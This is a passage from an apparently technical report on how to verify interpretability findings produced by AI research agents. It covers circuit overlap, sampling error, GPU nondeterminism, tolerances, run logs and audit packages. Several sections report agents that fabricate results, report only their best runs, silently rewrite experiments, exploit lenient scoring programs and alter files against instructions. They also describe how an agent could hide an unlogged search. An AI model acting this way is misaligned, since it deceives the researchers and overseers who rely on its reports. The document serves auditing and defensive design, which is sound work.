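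Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and compared each resulting circuit with the median one. In the greater-than task, the median circuit had 28 edges. Changing two settings (how the program combines scores, and which value replaces a removed activation) gave a 10-edge circuit with an overlap of only 0.086, which works out to three shared edges. Yet the two circuits reproduced the full model's answers about equally well, with errors on 20% and 19% of prompts. A checker who used the other settings would find a circuit that works about as well but appears to refute the first result.

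Some low scores overstate how much two runs disagree. Changing only the replacement value gave a 16-edge circuit that lies entirely inside the 28-edge circuit it was compared with, so the overlap was 16/28, or 0.571. The lowest score in the study, 0.071, comes from the name-choosing task, where circuits of nine and six edges shared one edge. All the circuits for that task disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so the score compares two circuits that both fail to explain the behaviour.

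A small set of edges recurs across many settings. Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small and collected 330 circuits, which together contained only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. Four edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits according to the paper's ranked list, although a figure caption gives the number as seven. One of the four runs from head 9.9 to the output. The Jaccard index gives such an edge the same weight as one that appears in a tenth of the circuits, and the researchers acknowledge that a weighted measure might show more stability.

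Settings should never cause a difference in a re-execution, because the manifest records them. In a replication, the checker should use the original settings first and vary them afterwards. Otherwise a mismatch could come from the settings, the new data or the claim itself.

### Choice of examples

When a finding is an average over prompts, the effect of choosing other prompts can be estimated from the standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation between prompts and n is the number of prompts. Suppose that removing a head lowers a score by 0.40 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error is 0.5/√20 = 0.11 with 20 prompts and 0.5/√200 = 0.035 with 200. The true average usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one, so with 20 prompts it is probably between about 0.18 and 0.62.

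A checker who draws new prompts adds a second error of the same size. The typical gap between the two averages is then √2 times either error alone, or 0.16 with 20 prompts each and 0.05 with 200. If the first average was 0.40 and the checker gets 0.15, the gap of 0.25 is unremarkable with 20 prompts but needs an explanation with 200. The mismatch between 0.66 and 0.72 in the acronym project is likewise no larger than expected from a sample of 20 examples.

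The 5% limit in MechEvalAgent's checklist amounts to 0.02 in this example. If the original and the replication each used 20 fresh prompts, a sound finding would pass only about 10% of the time. It would need about 4,800 prompts in each run to pass 95% of the time. The 5% limit suits a re-execution, which reuses the same prompts, but is far too strict for a replication on new data.

No such simple formula exists for a circuit, but a researcher can estimate its variability by bootstrapping. This means drawing a new dataset of the same size from the old one, with replacement, and repeating the whole search for a circuit. Méloux and colleagues did this 100 times for each combination of model and task and compared every pair of resulting circuits. The mean overlap was 0.561.

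This average covers very different cases. On subject-verb agreement ("The keys on the table *are*"), GPT-2 small gave the same circuit every time, an overlap of 1.00. On the greater-than task, the overlap for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was 0.33. The circuits vary partly because an edge's effect differs between prompts. On GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an exact edge score was often about half of its mean, and with EAP it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but the program must still cut the list somewhere. If it keeps 20 edges and the 20th and 21st have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in the average can swap them.

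Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its mean overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap resamples. They describe this threshold as tentative and ask for wider discussion. Only one of the eight model-task pairs for which they publish a bootstrap figure exceeds it. They think a circuit below the threshold should come with a caveat but need not be withdrawn.

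Two other tests in the study gave higher overlaps, 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. The paraphrasing test left out subject-verb agreement. On the five pairs it covered, the bootstrap average was only about 0.43, so the gap is wider than the headline figures imply. Oddly, rewording the prompts changed the circuits less than resampling them did. The bootstrap circuits were also much worse than those from newly generated data. On the name-choosing task in Llama-3.2-1B, they disagreed with the model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15%. Resampling alone is unlikely to do that much damage, so the tests probably also differed in circuit size or source data.

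Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, look for the causes of this variability and separate three kinds. The first appears when someone redraws prompts from the same source. They reduce it with a new scoring method, CEAP, which weights the gradients differently from EAP-IG. Suppose that, between the counterfactual prompt and the clean one, an activation rises by 4 in the first half of the path and stays constant in the second, while the gradient is 1 in the first half and 3 in the second. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient and gets 4 × 2 = 8. CEAP multiplies each change by the gradient at that point and gets 4 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 4, which is how much the activation moved the output. In tests on four models, each with four samples of 1,000 prompts per task, the circuits CEAP found from different samples overlapped at least as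 much as those from EAP-IG, and often more.

They call the second kind largely benign. It concerns a common score for how badly a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour:

U = |1 − Q_circuit / Q_model|

Here Q is the change in the output measure between the counterfactual and the clean prompt. If the model's Q is 0.80 and the circuit's is 0.75, U is about 0.06. If the model's Q is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.06, the gap is the same but U is 5. For one prompt, U was 0.267 with a 31-edge circuit and rose to around 80 when the program added more edges. Wu and colleagues found that the extreme scores came mostly from prompts where the model's Q was close to zero. A checker who compares two runs prompt by prompt should therefore look at both the difference between the two Q values and their ratio.

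The third kind persists. Wu and colleagues searched for a separate circuit for each prompt and found that GPT-2 small's circuits for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. They cite an earlier version of the study by Méloux and colleagues as evidence that paraphrasing changes circuits dramatically, but the ICML version reports its highest average overlap for paraphrasing. The results may be compatible, since Wu and colleagues compare circuits for single prompts and Méloux and colleagues compare averages over whole datasets. An average can stay stable as long as the mix of templates does, so a checker who wants to repeat it needs to know how many prompts came from each template.

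### Random seeds

In many interpretability experiments, the seed only determines which examples the program draws, so its effect is the sampling error described above. In others, it also determines the controls. If an agent compares one head with ten random heads, and the ten happen to include an important head, the gap will shrink. The agent can only measure how much the comparison depends on the draw by repeating it with other random heads.

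The seed has a much larger effect when the experiment trains something, such as a sparse autoencoder, whose features change from seed to seed. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) cites three studies in which differences in low-level computation during training changed the results about as much as a new seed did. A checker who retrains a dictionary or classifier on another machine should therefore treat the result as a run with a new seed, even if the seed number is the same.

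### Hardware, batching and precision

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits might add 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1000 and 4 first, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then rounds 1008 to 1010. The exact answer is 1008. Real machines keep more digits, but each number in a layer's output may be a sum of thousands of products, and a graphics card (GPU) splits such a sum into parts that it adds at the same time.

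Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) shows that the main cause of these differences is a change in batch size, the number of prompts that the GPU processes together. The GPU's programs split sums differently for different batch sizes, so a prompt can get slightly different numbers alone than among fifteen others. On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests at that moment. People often blame processor cores that finish in an unpredictable order, but running a language model forwards normally uses no operation that depends on which core finishes first, and the same matrix multiplication gives identical bits when a GPU repeats it 1,000 times.

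A second run can produce different text even with a fixed seed and a temperature of zero. At temperature zero, the program always picks the highest-scoring token. At higher temperatures it picks at random, and the seed fixes the random draws. Neither setting fixes the scores, so a rounding difference can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens, and the rest of the text then continues from a different token.

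Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the lab replaced the GPU programs with versions that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a test on a smaller model, this change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

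Others have since built on this work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the fixed-order programs to SGLang, software for serving language models. *LLM-42* (2026) also attributes differences between runs to changing batches, and traces how small differences carry over from layer to layer and from one generated token to the next.

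Interpretability researchers usually run the subject model themselves, so they can fix the batch size. Khatri measured how much activations change when the batch size varies, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B with batches of 4, 8 and 16 prompts. In bfloat16, changing the batch size shifted the activations at the end of the prompt by 0.5% to 1.3% of their norm. In float16, the shift was about an eighth as large. In 32-bit precision, at least 99.9% of the activations from Llama and Qwen were bit-for-bit identical.

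The factor of eight comes from the number of digits each format stores. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that bfloat16 stores 7 binary digits of a number's fraction, float16 stores 10 and 32-bit precision stores 23. The rounding step in bfloat16 is therefore 2³ = 8 times as large as in float16, and the step in float16 is 2¹³ = 8,192 times as large as in 32-bit precision. The smallest changes that the paper measured match both ratios exactly.

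These shifts rarely matter for a finding about fixed text. Khatri trained 768 probes, small classifiers that read activations, on tasks such as detecting whether a film review is positive. When the probes read the end of the prompt, a different batch size or precision changed 0.076% of their classifications. In 32-bit precision, changing only the batch size changed none of 201,960 classifications. The evidence covers only batches of at most 16 prompts, models of up to 8 billion parameters, and two easy classification tasks.

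Text the model generates is much less stable. In bfloat16, a change of batch size altered the first generated token for 2.1% of prompts, and by token 20 the two runs were on different tokens for 25% of prompts. Where the text had diverged by then, 12.9% of probe verdicts changed. An agent that studies activations on generated text should therefore store the tokens, so that a checker can feed them back to the model instead of generating them again. Averages can also hide changes that the raw outputs in the manifest would reveal. At token 20, accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points while 2.76% of the verdicts changed, because gains and losses nearly cancelled.

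Occasionally, a numerical effect ruins a result so completely that no tolerance for differences between runs would help. Gemma-3-4B's activations exceed the largest value that float16 can hold, so the program returned "not a number" for every output. Wu and colleagues had to drop the KL divergence, a common measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, because some probabilities in Pythia-160M rounded to exactly zero and made the measure infinite.

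PyTorch, the software behind most of this research, does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, or between CPUs and GPUs, even with the same seed (*Reproducibility*, 2026). It has a setting that makes operations repeatable where it can and stops with an error where it can't. Khatri used this setting and still found differences between batch sizes, because it only ensures the same result for the same batch.

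PyTorch's deterministic setting matters more for finding circuits with EAP than for activation patching. Activation patching only runs the model forwards, which is repeatable for a fixed batch. EAP also needs a backward pass, and three of PyTorch's four attention implementations don't give repeatable backward passes by default. An optional variant of the setting prints a warning and uses the unrepeatable versions anyway. Two runs of the same EAP script on one machine could therefore give slightly different scores and swap two edges near the cut-off.

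### What a package can promise

A finding's package can include a tolerance for each number, set in advance for each kind of change a checker might make. The table uses the invented finding that removing feature 7203 lowers a probability by 0.20.

| What the checker does | Should match exactly | Should fall within a declared interval | Should agree only in direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reruns the files with the same software, GPU type and batch size | Everything, if the script makes its operations repeatable | Nothing | Nothing |
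| Reruns the files on other hardware | File hashes, token numbers, row numbers, the 1,000 drawn passages | Strengths, probabilities, the drop of 0.20, the count of 400 passages where the feature fires | Nothing |
| Draws new passages | Hashes of the model and dictionary | The 40% of passages where the feature fires, and the drop of 0.20 | Nothing |
| Trains a new dictionary or uses another method of removal | Hash of the model | Only what the agent has already measured across several dictionaries or methods | A drop in the probability that is larger than for control features |

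The two kinds of interval come from different calculations. To set a tolerance for reruns on other hardware, the agent can run its own command with several batch sizes and, if possible, on a second type of GPU. If the average drop stays between 0.199 and 0.202 across these runs, a tolerance of ±0.005 is reasonable. The count of 400 also needs a hardware tolerance, because some passages lie close to the feature's threshold and may cross it in a rerun.

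For new passages, the interval comes from sampling error. Among 1,000 new passages, the share where the feature fires should fall within about 4 percentage points of 40% in 95% of replications. If the drop varies between passages with a standard deviation of 0.25, the new average over about 400 passages should fall within about 0.035 of the old one.

Without a control, checking only the direction of the change is a weak test, because the probability would fall in about half of all replications even if the feature had no effect. The package should therefore require the drop to exceed the drops from a set of random features. A feature no different from the others would produce a larger drop than all 19 random ones only one time in 20.

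For a circuit, the package should include the exact list of edges for checking a re-execution, and the mean overlap between bootstrap circuits for checking a replication. If the agent's own circuits overlap by 0.56 on average, a checker's finding of 0.55 is ordinary variation, but it would be a warning if the agent's circuits had overlapped by 0.95. This comparison is more informative than a fixed threshold of 0.8, which tests whether the circuit is stable but not whether the second run agrees with the first.

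### Why the tolerance has to come first

A checker who has seen both numbers can choose a tolerance that supports either verdict. If the second run gives a drop of 0.15 instead of 0.20, someone who trusts the finding can call the 25% difference normal variation, and a sceptic can apply a 5% limit and reject the result. A research agent has the same freedom if it sets its own pass marks, as one did in Hans and Bilionis's study.

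*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of setting the limit in advance. Its method checks whether a company that serves a language model runs it as advertised, while allowing for harmless numerical noise. The verifier first runs the correct set-up on trusted machines and uses the variation in the results to set a threshold. The verifier then flags a company only if its results fall outside that threshold. In the paper's tests, more than 98% of tokens matched when both sides used the same seed, but a rule that required a perfect match would still have failed honest companies.

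A tolerance can also be too wide. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted two types of GPU for one model, results from honest runs varied more, and it became harder to notice that a company had used a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. An agent could exploit this by declaring an interval so wide that its finding can't fail. For example, a tolerance of ±0.20 around a drop of 0.20 would count a second run with no drop as a success. The interval has to exclude the result that the checker would expect if the claim were false.

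An exact match passes any tolerance, but it shows only that the code is deterministic and the files are complete. In the example with 20 prompts, a script with a fixed seed will return 0.40 on every rerun, but even after a hundred reruns the true average may be anywhere between 0.18 and 0.62. Khatri repeated all the probe training and testing from stored activations, and all 7,776 results were identical. Khatri notes that this does not show how much a probe would change with another training seed, which was not measured.

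An exact match can be suspicious. If a checker runs a 16-bit model on a different type of GPU and reproduces every probability to the last digit, the script may be reading stored results instead of running the model.

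## What record of the agent's own search is needed?

The tolerances in the last section apply to the experiments an agent reports, which may be a small part of those it ran. In the invented manifest for feature 7203, the seed for drawing court passages is 17. A checker can repeat that draw exactly, but the manifest doesn't show whether the agent also tried seeds 1 to 16 and got weaker results. To find out, the checker needs the run record, the log of everything the agent did on the way to its finding.

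### How a search can produce an effect that isn't there

Suppose an agent tests whether removing a feature changes a model's output, and the feature does nothing. Because prompts differ, a test at the 5% significance level will still show an effect one time in twenty. If the agent tests 20 such features and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The agent can then write up only that feature and save only the script that tested it, and rerunning the script will reproduce the false positive.

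Trying one intervention at each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, with three ways of measuring the output, makes 36 tests. If the tests are independent and the intervention has no real effect, the probability of at least one false positive at the 5% significance level is 84%. Tests on the same prompts usually overlap in what they measure, which lowers that probability, but a reader can't work out by how much without knowing which tests the agent ran.

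Repeating one experiment and keeping the best run has a similar effect. If a circuit's score averages 0.60 over different seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of ten runs will average about 0.68. A checker who uses the saved seed will get the same score as the best run, but one who uses a new seed will probably get something near 0.60 and not know why.

An agent usually has to test many ideas to find much, and it should report how many tests it ran. A reader who knows there were 20 tests can require the best result to pass at 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which brings the chance of any false positive back to about 5%. Alternatively, the agent can search freely on one set of passages and then test its final claim once on another. That last test has a 5% false-positive rate however long the search was, provided the agent never looked at the second set. A checker can use the run record to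 see whether it did.

A replication on new prompts will also usually expose a false positive, since a feature with no effect will pass again only one time in twenty. If the replication fails and the log lists 19 discarded features, the checker has reason to suspect a false positive before suspecting a difference in set-up.

### Agents that reported only their best runs

According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues tested Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, two systems that take a machine learning project from hypothesis to written paper. The agents fabricated results when experiments didn't go as expected, and they also ran an experiment several times and reported only the best outcome. Shah described these cases at a conference on research integrity in Vancouver. Samuel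 Schmidgall, who helped develop Agent Laboratory, said the core findings were worth taking seriously and added that such systems come with warnings about the need for human oversight.

Rerunning the agent's code exposes a fabricated number, since no code produces it, but not a number selected as the best of several runs, since the code for that run reproduces it.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), which appears to be the preprint behind the talk, traces the selection to an internal reward mechanism that the systems use to decide, after seeing the results, which experiments to report. The systems also tended to choose benchmarks on which earlier methods had done well, or the first few on the list they received. Neither system peeked at the test data. An AI auditor detected selective reporting, unsuitable benchmarks and misused metrics significantly more often when it could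 read the logs. The preprint therefore recommends that journals and conferences require the complete logs and code for research that AI systems carry out on their own.

An agent can also change the experiment partway through. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI agents produce a machine learning paper, three of which failed. In one, the plan was to combine two published methods, one of which searches over possible future actions. Training hit a time limit after 1% of its steps, and the agent rewrote the script around a simpler standard method, which it called more efficient. Someone who received only the final script could run it without learning that it no longer tested the original idea.

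Reviewers sometimes suspect from the write-up alone that an agent reported its results selectively. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to six days on research questions from unpublished conference papers, and the papers' own authors graded the results. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents ran hundreds of experiments. One grader wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". The study includes the agents' repositories and logs, so others can check whether the grader was right.

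### A package that keeps the failures

Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) propose a format that stores the search together with its result in *The Last Human-Written Paper*. They argue that research branches and backtracks, but papers present it as a linear story. Their Agent-Native Research Artifact (ARA) is a four-layer folder of text files, code and data that an AI agent can read and run, and the paper becomes one summary of the folder.

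| Layer | Folder | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | /logic | The problem, the method, and each claim with the result that would refute it and a pointer to its experiment |
| Code | /src | The code; each setting with its rationale and the range searched; software versions, hardware and seeds |
| Exploration | /trace | A tree of questions, decisions, experiments, dead ends and changes of direction |
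| Evidence | /evidence | Exact results, training curves and logs |

The exploration layer is the most directly relevant to selective reporting. It gives each dead end its own entry, with the hypothesis, how it failed and the lesson, so if an agent searched 20 features and one worked, the record would also include the 19 failures. The code layer similarly records the range searched for settings such as a threshold.

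Liu and colleagues measured how much ordinary papers leave out. They used PaperBench, a test in which agents reproduce machine learning research, with 8,921 requirements that experts wrote for 23 papers from ICML 2024. The papers fully specify only 45.4% of these requirements, and only 37.3% of those about writing code. Missing settings account for about a quarter of all the gaps. The comparison used only the papers' text, so released code may fill some of the gaps. The researchers also analysed 24,008 agent runs on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning tasks, and found that failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the money spent. A report that includes only the successes would omit most of what those agents did.

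Each event in an ARA has a tag for its origin: "user", "ai-suggested", "ai-executed" or "user-revised". An AI suggestion keeps its tag until the researcher explicitly confirms it. In joint work, a reader can use the tags to see whether a person or the agent chose the layer to study. When an agent works alone, nobody confirms anything, and a reader can't tell from the tags whether a choice was considered or a guess.

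### The three levels of the Seal

The ARA Seal is a certificate that a package can earn at three levels. Level 1 is an automatic check of form that takes seconds. Every claim must have a statement, a status, a condition that would refute it and a pointer to an existing experiment. At level 2, an AI agent reads the package without running anything and scores it from 1 to 5 on six points, including whether the cited experiments support the claims. A causal claim, for example, needs an experiment that isolates the cause.

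At level 3 an agent runs the code. It first tests the claims that matter most, such as the paper's main contributions and claims that many others depend on. It uses little data or short training and checks whether the effect goes in the claimed direction. The conference sets a computing budget. If testing a claim would exceed it, the agent marks the claim as unverified and estimates how much computing the test would need. The certificate lists the outcome for every claim, along with the time and a hash of the software environment.

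A reduced test of direction works well for large effects. With the standard deviation of 0.25 assumed earlier, ten passages would show the correct direction of feature 7203's drop of 0.20 more than 99% of the time. If the true drop were 0.02, they would do so only about 60% of the time, hardly better than chance. The reduced test also has to use the original subject model and dictionary, because a test on GPT-2 small can't check a claim about a model with 8 billion parameters.

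The Seal can't establish that the exploration tree is complete. Level 2 scores the integrity of the exploration record, but the scoring agent sees only what is in the folder. Reviewers receive a note if the tree contains no dead ends, because that suggests a tidied-up history. The note doesn't affect the result, and a research agent could avoid it by recording one failure out of nineteen.

Liu and colleagues compared agents that worked from an ARA with agents that had the paper and its code repository. The ARA raised accuracy on questions about the research from 72.4% to 93.7%, and the success rate for reproduction from 57.4% to 64.4%. Better records evidently help an agent find out what researchers did much more than they help it get the experiment to work. The PaperBench papers predate the format, so their ARAs were translated from existing material, not kept by an agent during the work.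 Liu and colleagues provide a compiler for such translations, but given only a paper, it can't recover failures the paper omits.

On five open-ended RE-Bench tasks, a record of earlier failures sped agents up, but it could also keep a capable agent from trying anything previous runs hadn't. A checker faces the same risk. If the log shows that the agent ruled out layers 1 to 11, the checker may look only at layer 12, even if a bug made the other layers seem empty.

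### Keeping the answers from the checker

As in MechEvalAgent's replications, the agent that runs the level 3 test never sees the reported numbers. It receives only the core code and a description of the method. ARA stores the exact results in a separate folder, so the organisers can easily withhold them.

A run record makes it harder to hide the original results from a checker, because it contains them. An ARA entry for an experiment includes its metrics, and a saved notebook usually shows results under the code. The checker should rerun the claim and submit its own numbers before it receives the log. This also keeps the agent's earlier failures from limiting what the checker tries first.

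*Infinity Machine* describes a stricter separation. Its final checker receives the problem and the proposed solution, but not the original scoring program, and has no network access. It writes its own scoring program and tries it on cases it constructs, and the surrounding software then compares the two values. The agents that propose solutions see only a public score, and where a task has hidden data, those data determine the result. These precautions were needed because agents exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually within a single round. In one run, however, a score written by an agent had its direction reversed, and none of the checks caught it. A blind checker in interpretability could likewise confirm that removing a head lowers a score by 0.12 and fail to notice that the score rewards wrong answers.

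Fresh runs can reveal faults that the stored evidence can't. *From Prose to Properties* (2026), which tests the claims in ARA packages, found a paper that states one value for a setting while its released code uses another. It classed the case as inconclusive because no preset rule covered it. The evidence for the method is weak because AI systems did nearly all the reviewing. The only human check was that the source papers' authors confirmed two errors.

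### Frozen plans and complete histories

Three months after ARA appeared, *XScientist* (2026) presented a system for long-running AI research that exports its projects in ARA form. The system versions a project much as Git versions software, storing each step in the exploration graph with its code, outputs, content hashes and a way to rerun it. Failed branches and repaired experiments stay connected to the claims in the final paper. This is more useful to a checker than a written lesson, because the checker can rerun a failed branch to see whether it really fails.

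*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, the October 2026 study in which a reviewing agent reran every draft, uses plainer records. The research agent can add entries but not change earlier ones. It commits its plans before the experiments that use them, marks each claim as exploratory or not, and saves every request to an outside AI model with the response and the cost. The package also has a list of file hashes and a single command that regenerates every reported number, table and figure without calling any AI model. A checker needs no account with an AI company and can still run the command after the companies retire their models.

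However, the command takes the stored AI responses as given. *Lost in the bf16 Cast* (2026), a study of compressed language models, states this limit. A second AI system reproduced one analysis byte for byte from the saved scores and generated text, but it did not rerun the language models. Interpretability researchers can do better when the subject model's weights are public, and their verification command should then rerun the subject model and leave out only the research agent.

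Recording every attempt matters for whole projects as much as for single tests. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* reports five consecutive runs rather than only the best one. Its pre-registration, a plan fixed before the results, covered four of them. An amendment added the remaining run, an earlier pilot, after the results of three later runs were known. The paper discloses this, so readers can decide whether to count the pilot.

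Repeated review is another way to select. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an AI agent designed, ran and wrote up a series of studies, which AI reviewers had to approve. The agent archived every review word for word, including refusals. The reviewers approved the main study only in round 21. If the agent had kept just the approval, a reader might have thought the study passed at once. The rounds did correct mistakes. For example, the agent had wrongly excluded an instance, and correcting this changed one result from 9 of 31 to 9 of 32. But in both the main study and eight further studies, which were approved after 3 to 11 rounds, the round just before approval still produced substantive objections, so approval is weak evidence that no errors remained.

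### Who should write the log?

An AI agent writes ARA's exploration tree. At the end of each session, it follows written instructions to read through the conversation, tool outputs and code changes, pick out the events that matter for the research, and file them. The researcher doesn't have to document the work, but an AI system, possibly the same one that did the research, decides which events matter. The format also removes hedges to save space, so the record could omit a remark that a result might be noise.

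A log written by the agent tends to repeat the agent's errors. Trehan and Chopra had their coding agent write a summary after each session, mainly to help its memory. They also report that the agents commonly declared success despite obvious failures. An agent that mistakes a failure for a success will probably record it as a success.

*K-Dense BYOK* (2026), an open-source research assistant, keeps two records. The agent writes a notebook of what it thought it was doing, and can add entries but not erase them. Separately, the software logs every action and hashes every file the action touched. Its developers reason that "a record the agent could author would not be evidence about the agent". The software around the agents in *Infinity Machine* likewise records their tool calls itself and ignores their own accounts of what they ran.

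TRACE, the auditing framework in Hagar's *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), saves the full text sent to the AI model before each step, the definition and use of every tool, and all changes to files. The agent can't see the logging component. TRACE also stores both the model name the researcher requested and the identifier of the model that answered, because a company can change the model behind a name.

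Logging software can also miss parts of a search. Suppose an agent writes one script that tries all 12 layers with three metrics and prints only the largest effect. A log of tool calls will contain one command and one number. If the software also saved the script, a reader can count the 36 tests but can't recover the other 35 results from the log. Logging in the program that runs the subject model is safer, because it records each intervention separately. The agent that studied head 9.9 worked under roughly these conditions, because it could reach GPT-2 small only through four tools that a separate program ran. Agents that write their own code can do more kinds of experiment, and their records need more care.

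The agent's notes are still worth keeping, since a list of commands doesn't show why the agent abandoned a layer. They should go in a separate file and be treated as the agent's own statements. The automatic log should be stored where the agent has no permission to write, because agents assigned to check work have altered files against instructions.

### What hashes and timestamps prove

*K-Dense BYOK* also chains its records with hashes. In a chained log, the hash of each entry covers the entry and the hash before it:

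hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function. Changing entry 5 changes h₅, then h₆, and so on to the end. Anyone who holds the last hash can tell if someone has altered, removed or reordered an earlier entry. But whoever controls the log can rewrite entry 5 and recompute every later hash in moments. The chain protects the log only once someone outside the project has a copy of a hash. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) does this by putting its frozen list of claims, raw tool outputs, event log and file hashes on Zenodo, a public research archive.

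A Git commit takes its date from the computer that makes it, and the user can set that date to anything, so a date from a public archive is better evidence that a file existed by that date. If the archive received the plan before the experiment ran, the archived plan was not adjusted to fit that experiment's results.

Hashes and dated plans cannot reveal an experiment that nobody logged. An agent could test 20 features in an unrecorded session, pick the winner, archive a plan to test that one feature and then run the test as if for the first time. Every hash and date would still be correct. Billing records offer a partial check. The AI company's charges should match the calls in the log, so a large gap would suggest missing sessions. This check is weak for small subject models, because a whole round of patching may take seconds on the researcher's own computer and add little to the bill.

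A correct hash does not make a finding true, as *Autonomous Analysis of Thermoelectric Materials Big Data by Multi-Agentic AI* (2026) acknowledges about its own saved records.

### A search can be audited but not repeated

Running the research agent again starts a new investigation with different dead ends, which can't show whether the first agent tested 20 features. The original log is the only evidence of that, so someone has to preserve it and someone else has to audit it.

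An auditor can replay much of the log without the research agent. The tool calls are text, so a program can rerun them in order on the same subject model and compare the results with the recorded ones. The replay should include a sample of the failures. If a discarded feature has a strong effect in the replay, the agent recorded it wrongly or a bug in the original run hid the effect.

The main obstacle to auditing the record is its size. One experiment in the thermoelectric study left 4,632 files in 100 folders, about 29 GiB in total, including 627 Python scripts. At one minute per file, an auditor would need about 77 hours to look at them all. The human authors say they did not check every AI output line by line.

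AI systems could do some of the reading if they do it well, and *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a way to measure this. AI auditors receive 50 claims from each research agent, some of them deliberately corrupted, along with the agent's research files. The auditors have no network access or permission to change anything, and their score depends on which corrupted claims they identify. A companion experiment compares machine learning researchers who have only the code and the report with others who also have the agent's saved states and an AI auditor to question. With four participants in each group, it can detect only a very large difference.

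### What 936 AI-written studies showed when someone ran the code

The largest trial of agents reviewing one another's research ran for 12 weeks from August 19, 2026 on alphaXiv, a site for discussing research preprints. Agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies with code and data, and mechanistic interpretability was among the main subjects. People chose the broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses and study designs.

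According to passages that Times Higher Education quotes from the experiment's paper, agents that judged a manuscript by its text alone often missed errors in the code. The agents also "frequently overstated null findings". One laboratory set up a journal with AI authors, editors and reviewers. Its reviewers ran the code and data, and they caught flaws that text-only AI reviews had missed.

Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026), a Vietnamese news article that draws on the science site Hayadan, reports that when serious review comments were tested by rerunning code and comparing data, the main conclusion was reversed in 77 of 156 cases. On these contested points, reading alone gave the right answer about half the time. The figure doesn't mean that half of the 936 studies were wrong, because it covers only cases in which a reviewer had already raised an important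 objection.

The Russian news report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) describes a blind comparison in which two AI judges read and rated 202 of the AI agents' studies and similar human preprints. The agents' studies averaged 9.32 out of 10 for how well the claims matched the evidence, against 7.23 for the human preprints, and 9.02 against 7.00 for experimental rigour. An AI judge that rates a manuscript can give high scores for careful wording and a detailed method section without checking whether the code does what the text describes.

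The agents reported negative findings as often as positive ones, and some publicly withdrew a main claim before publication. The organisers have released the manuscripts, code, data, reviews and about 9,500 messages between agents, so outsiders can examine much of the search behind each study. The record of human involvement is weaker, because the laboratories themselves reported how much people had steered the agents and the organisers could not fully verify those reports.

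## What does a rerun cost as models grow?

The time and money needed to check an agent's work depend on which part the checker repeats. Rerunning one finding with its existing dictionary takes minutes of computing on a small model. Retraining the dictionary takes a day or more, and for some types of dictionary it takes several months of one processor's time. Repeating the whole investigation also means paying for the research agent, whose bill depends more on the number of steps it takes than on the size of the subject model.

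A common processor for this work is the H100, an Nvidia GPU with 80 GB of memory. It can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and good code reaches about half that speed. Rental prices vary by provider and month. At half speed and an assumed price of $3 an hour, a dollar buys about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations.

### How much space activations take

A file of stored activations has the size

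tokens × sites × width × bytes per number.

A site is one place in the network where the program reads activations, and the width is how many numbers it reads there for each token. Gemma 2 2B has a width of 2,304, and in bfloat16 each number takes two bytes. A finding on 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens, read at one site, needs 100,000 tokens × 1 site × 2,304 numbers × 2 bytes, or about 0.46 GB of activations.

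| Contents | Tokens | Sites | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token from each of 1,000 prompts | 1,000 | 1 | 4.6 MB |
| Every token of 1,000 short prompts | 100,000 | 1 | 0.46 GB |
| Training text for a small dictionary | 50 million | 1 | 230 GB |
| A billion tokens at one site | 1 billion | 1 | 4.6 TB |
| A billion tokens at every site that Gemma Scope covers | 1 billion | 78 | about 360 TB |

Each of the model's 26 layers has three of the 78 sites: the output of the attention heads, the output of the feedforward network, and the running total. The last row is calculated as if all the sites were equally wide.

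Most findings need much less than 0.46 GB. The manifest for feature 7203 stores one activation per passage, as in the first row. A checker who has the weights can recompute every activation from the token numbers, which fit in 0.4 MB for all 1,000 prompts.

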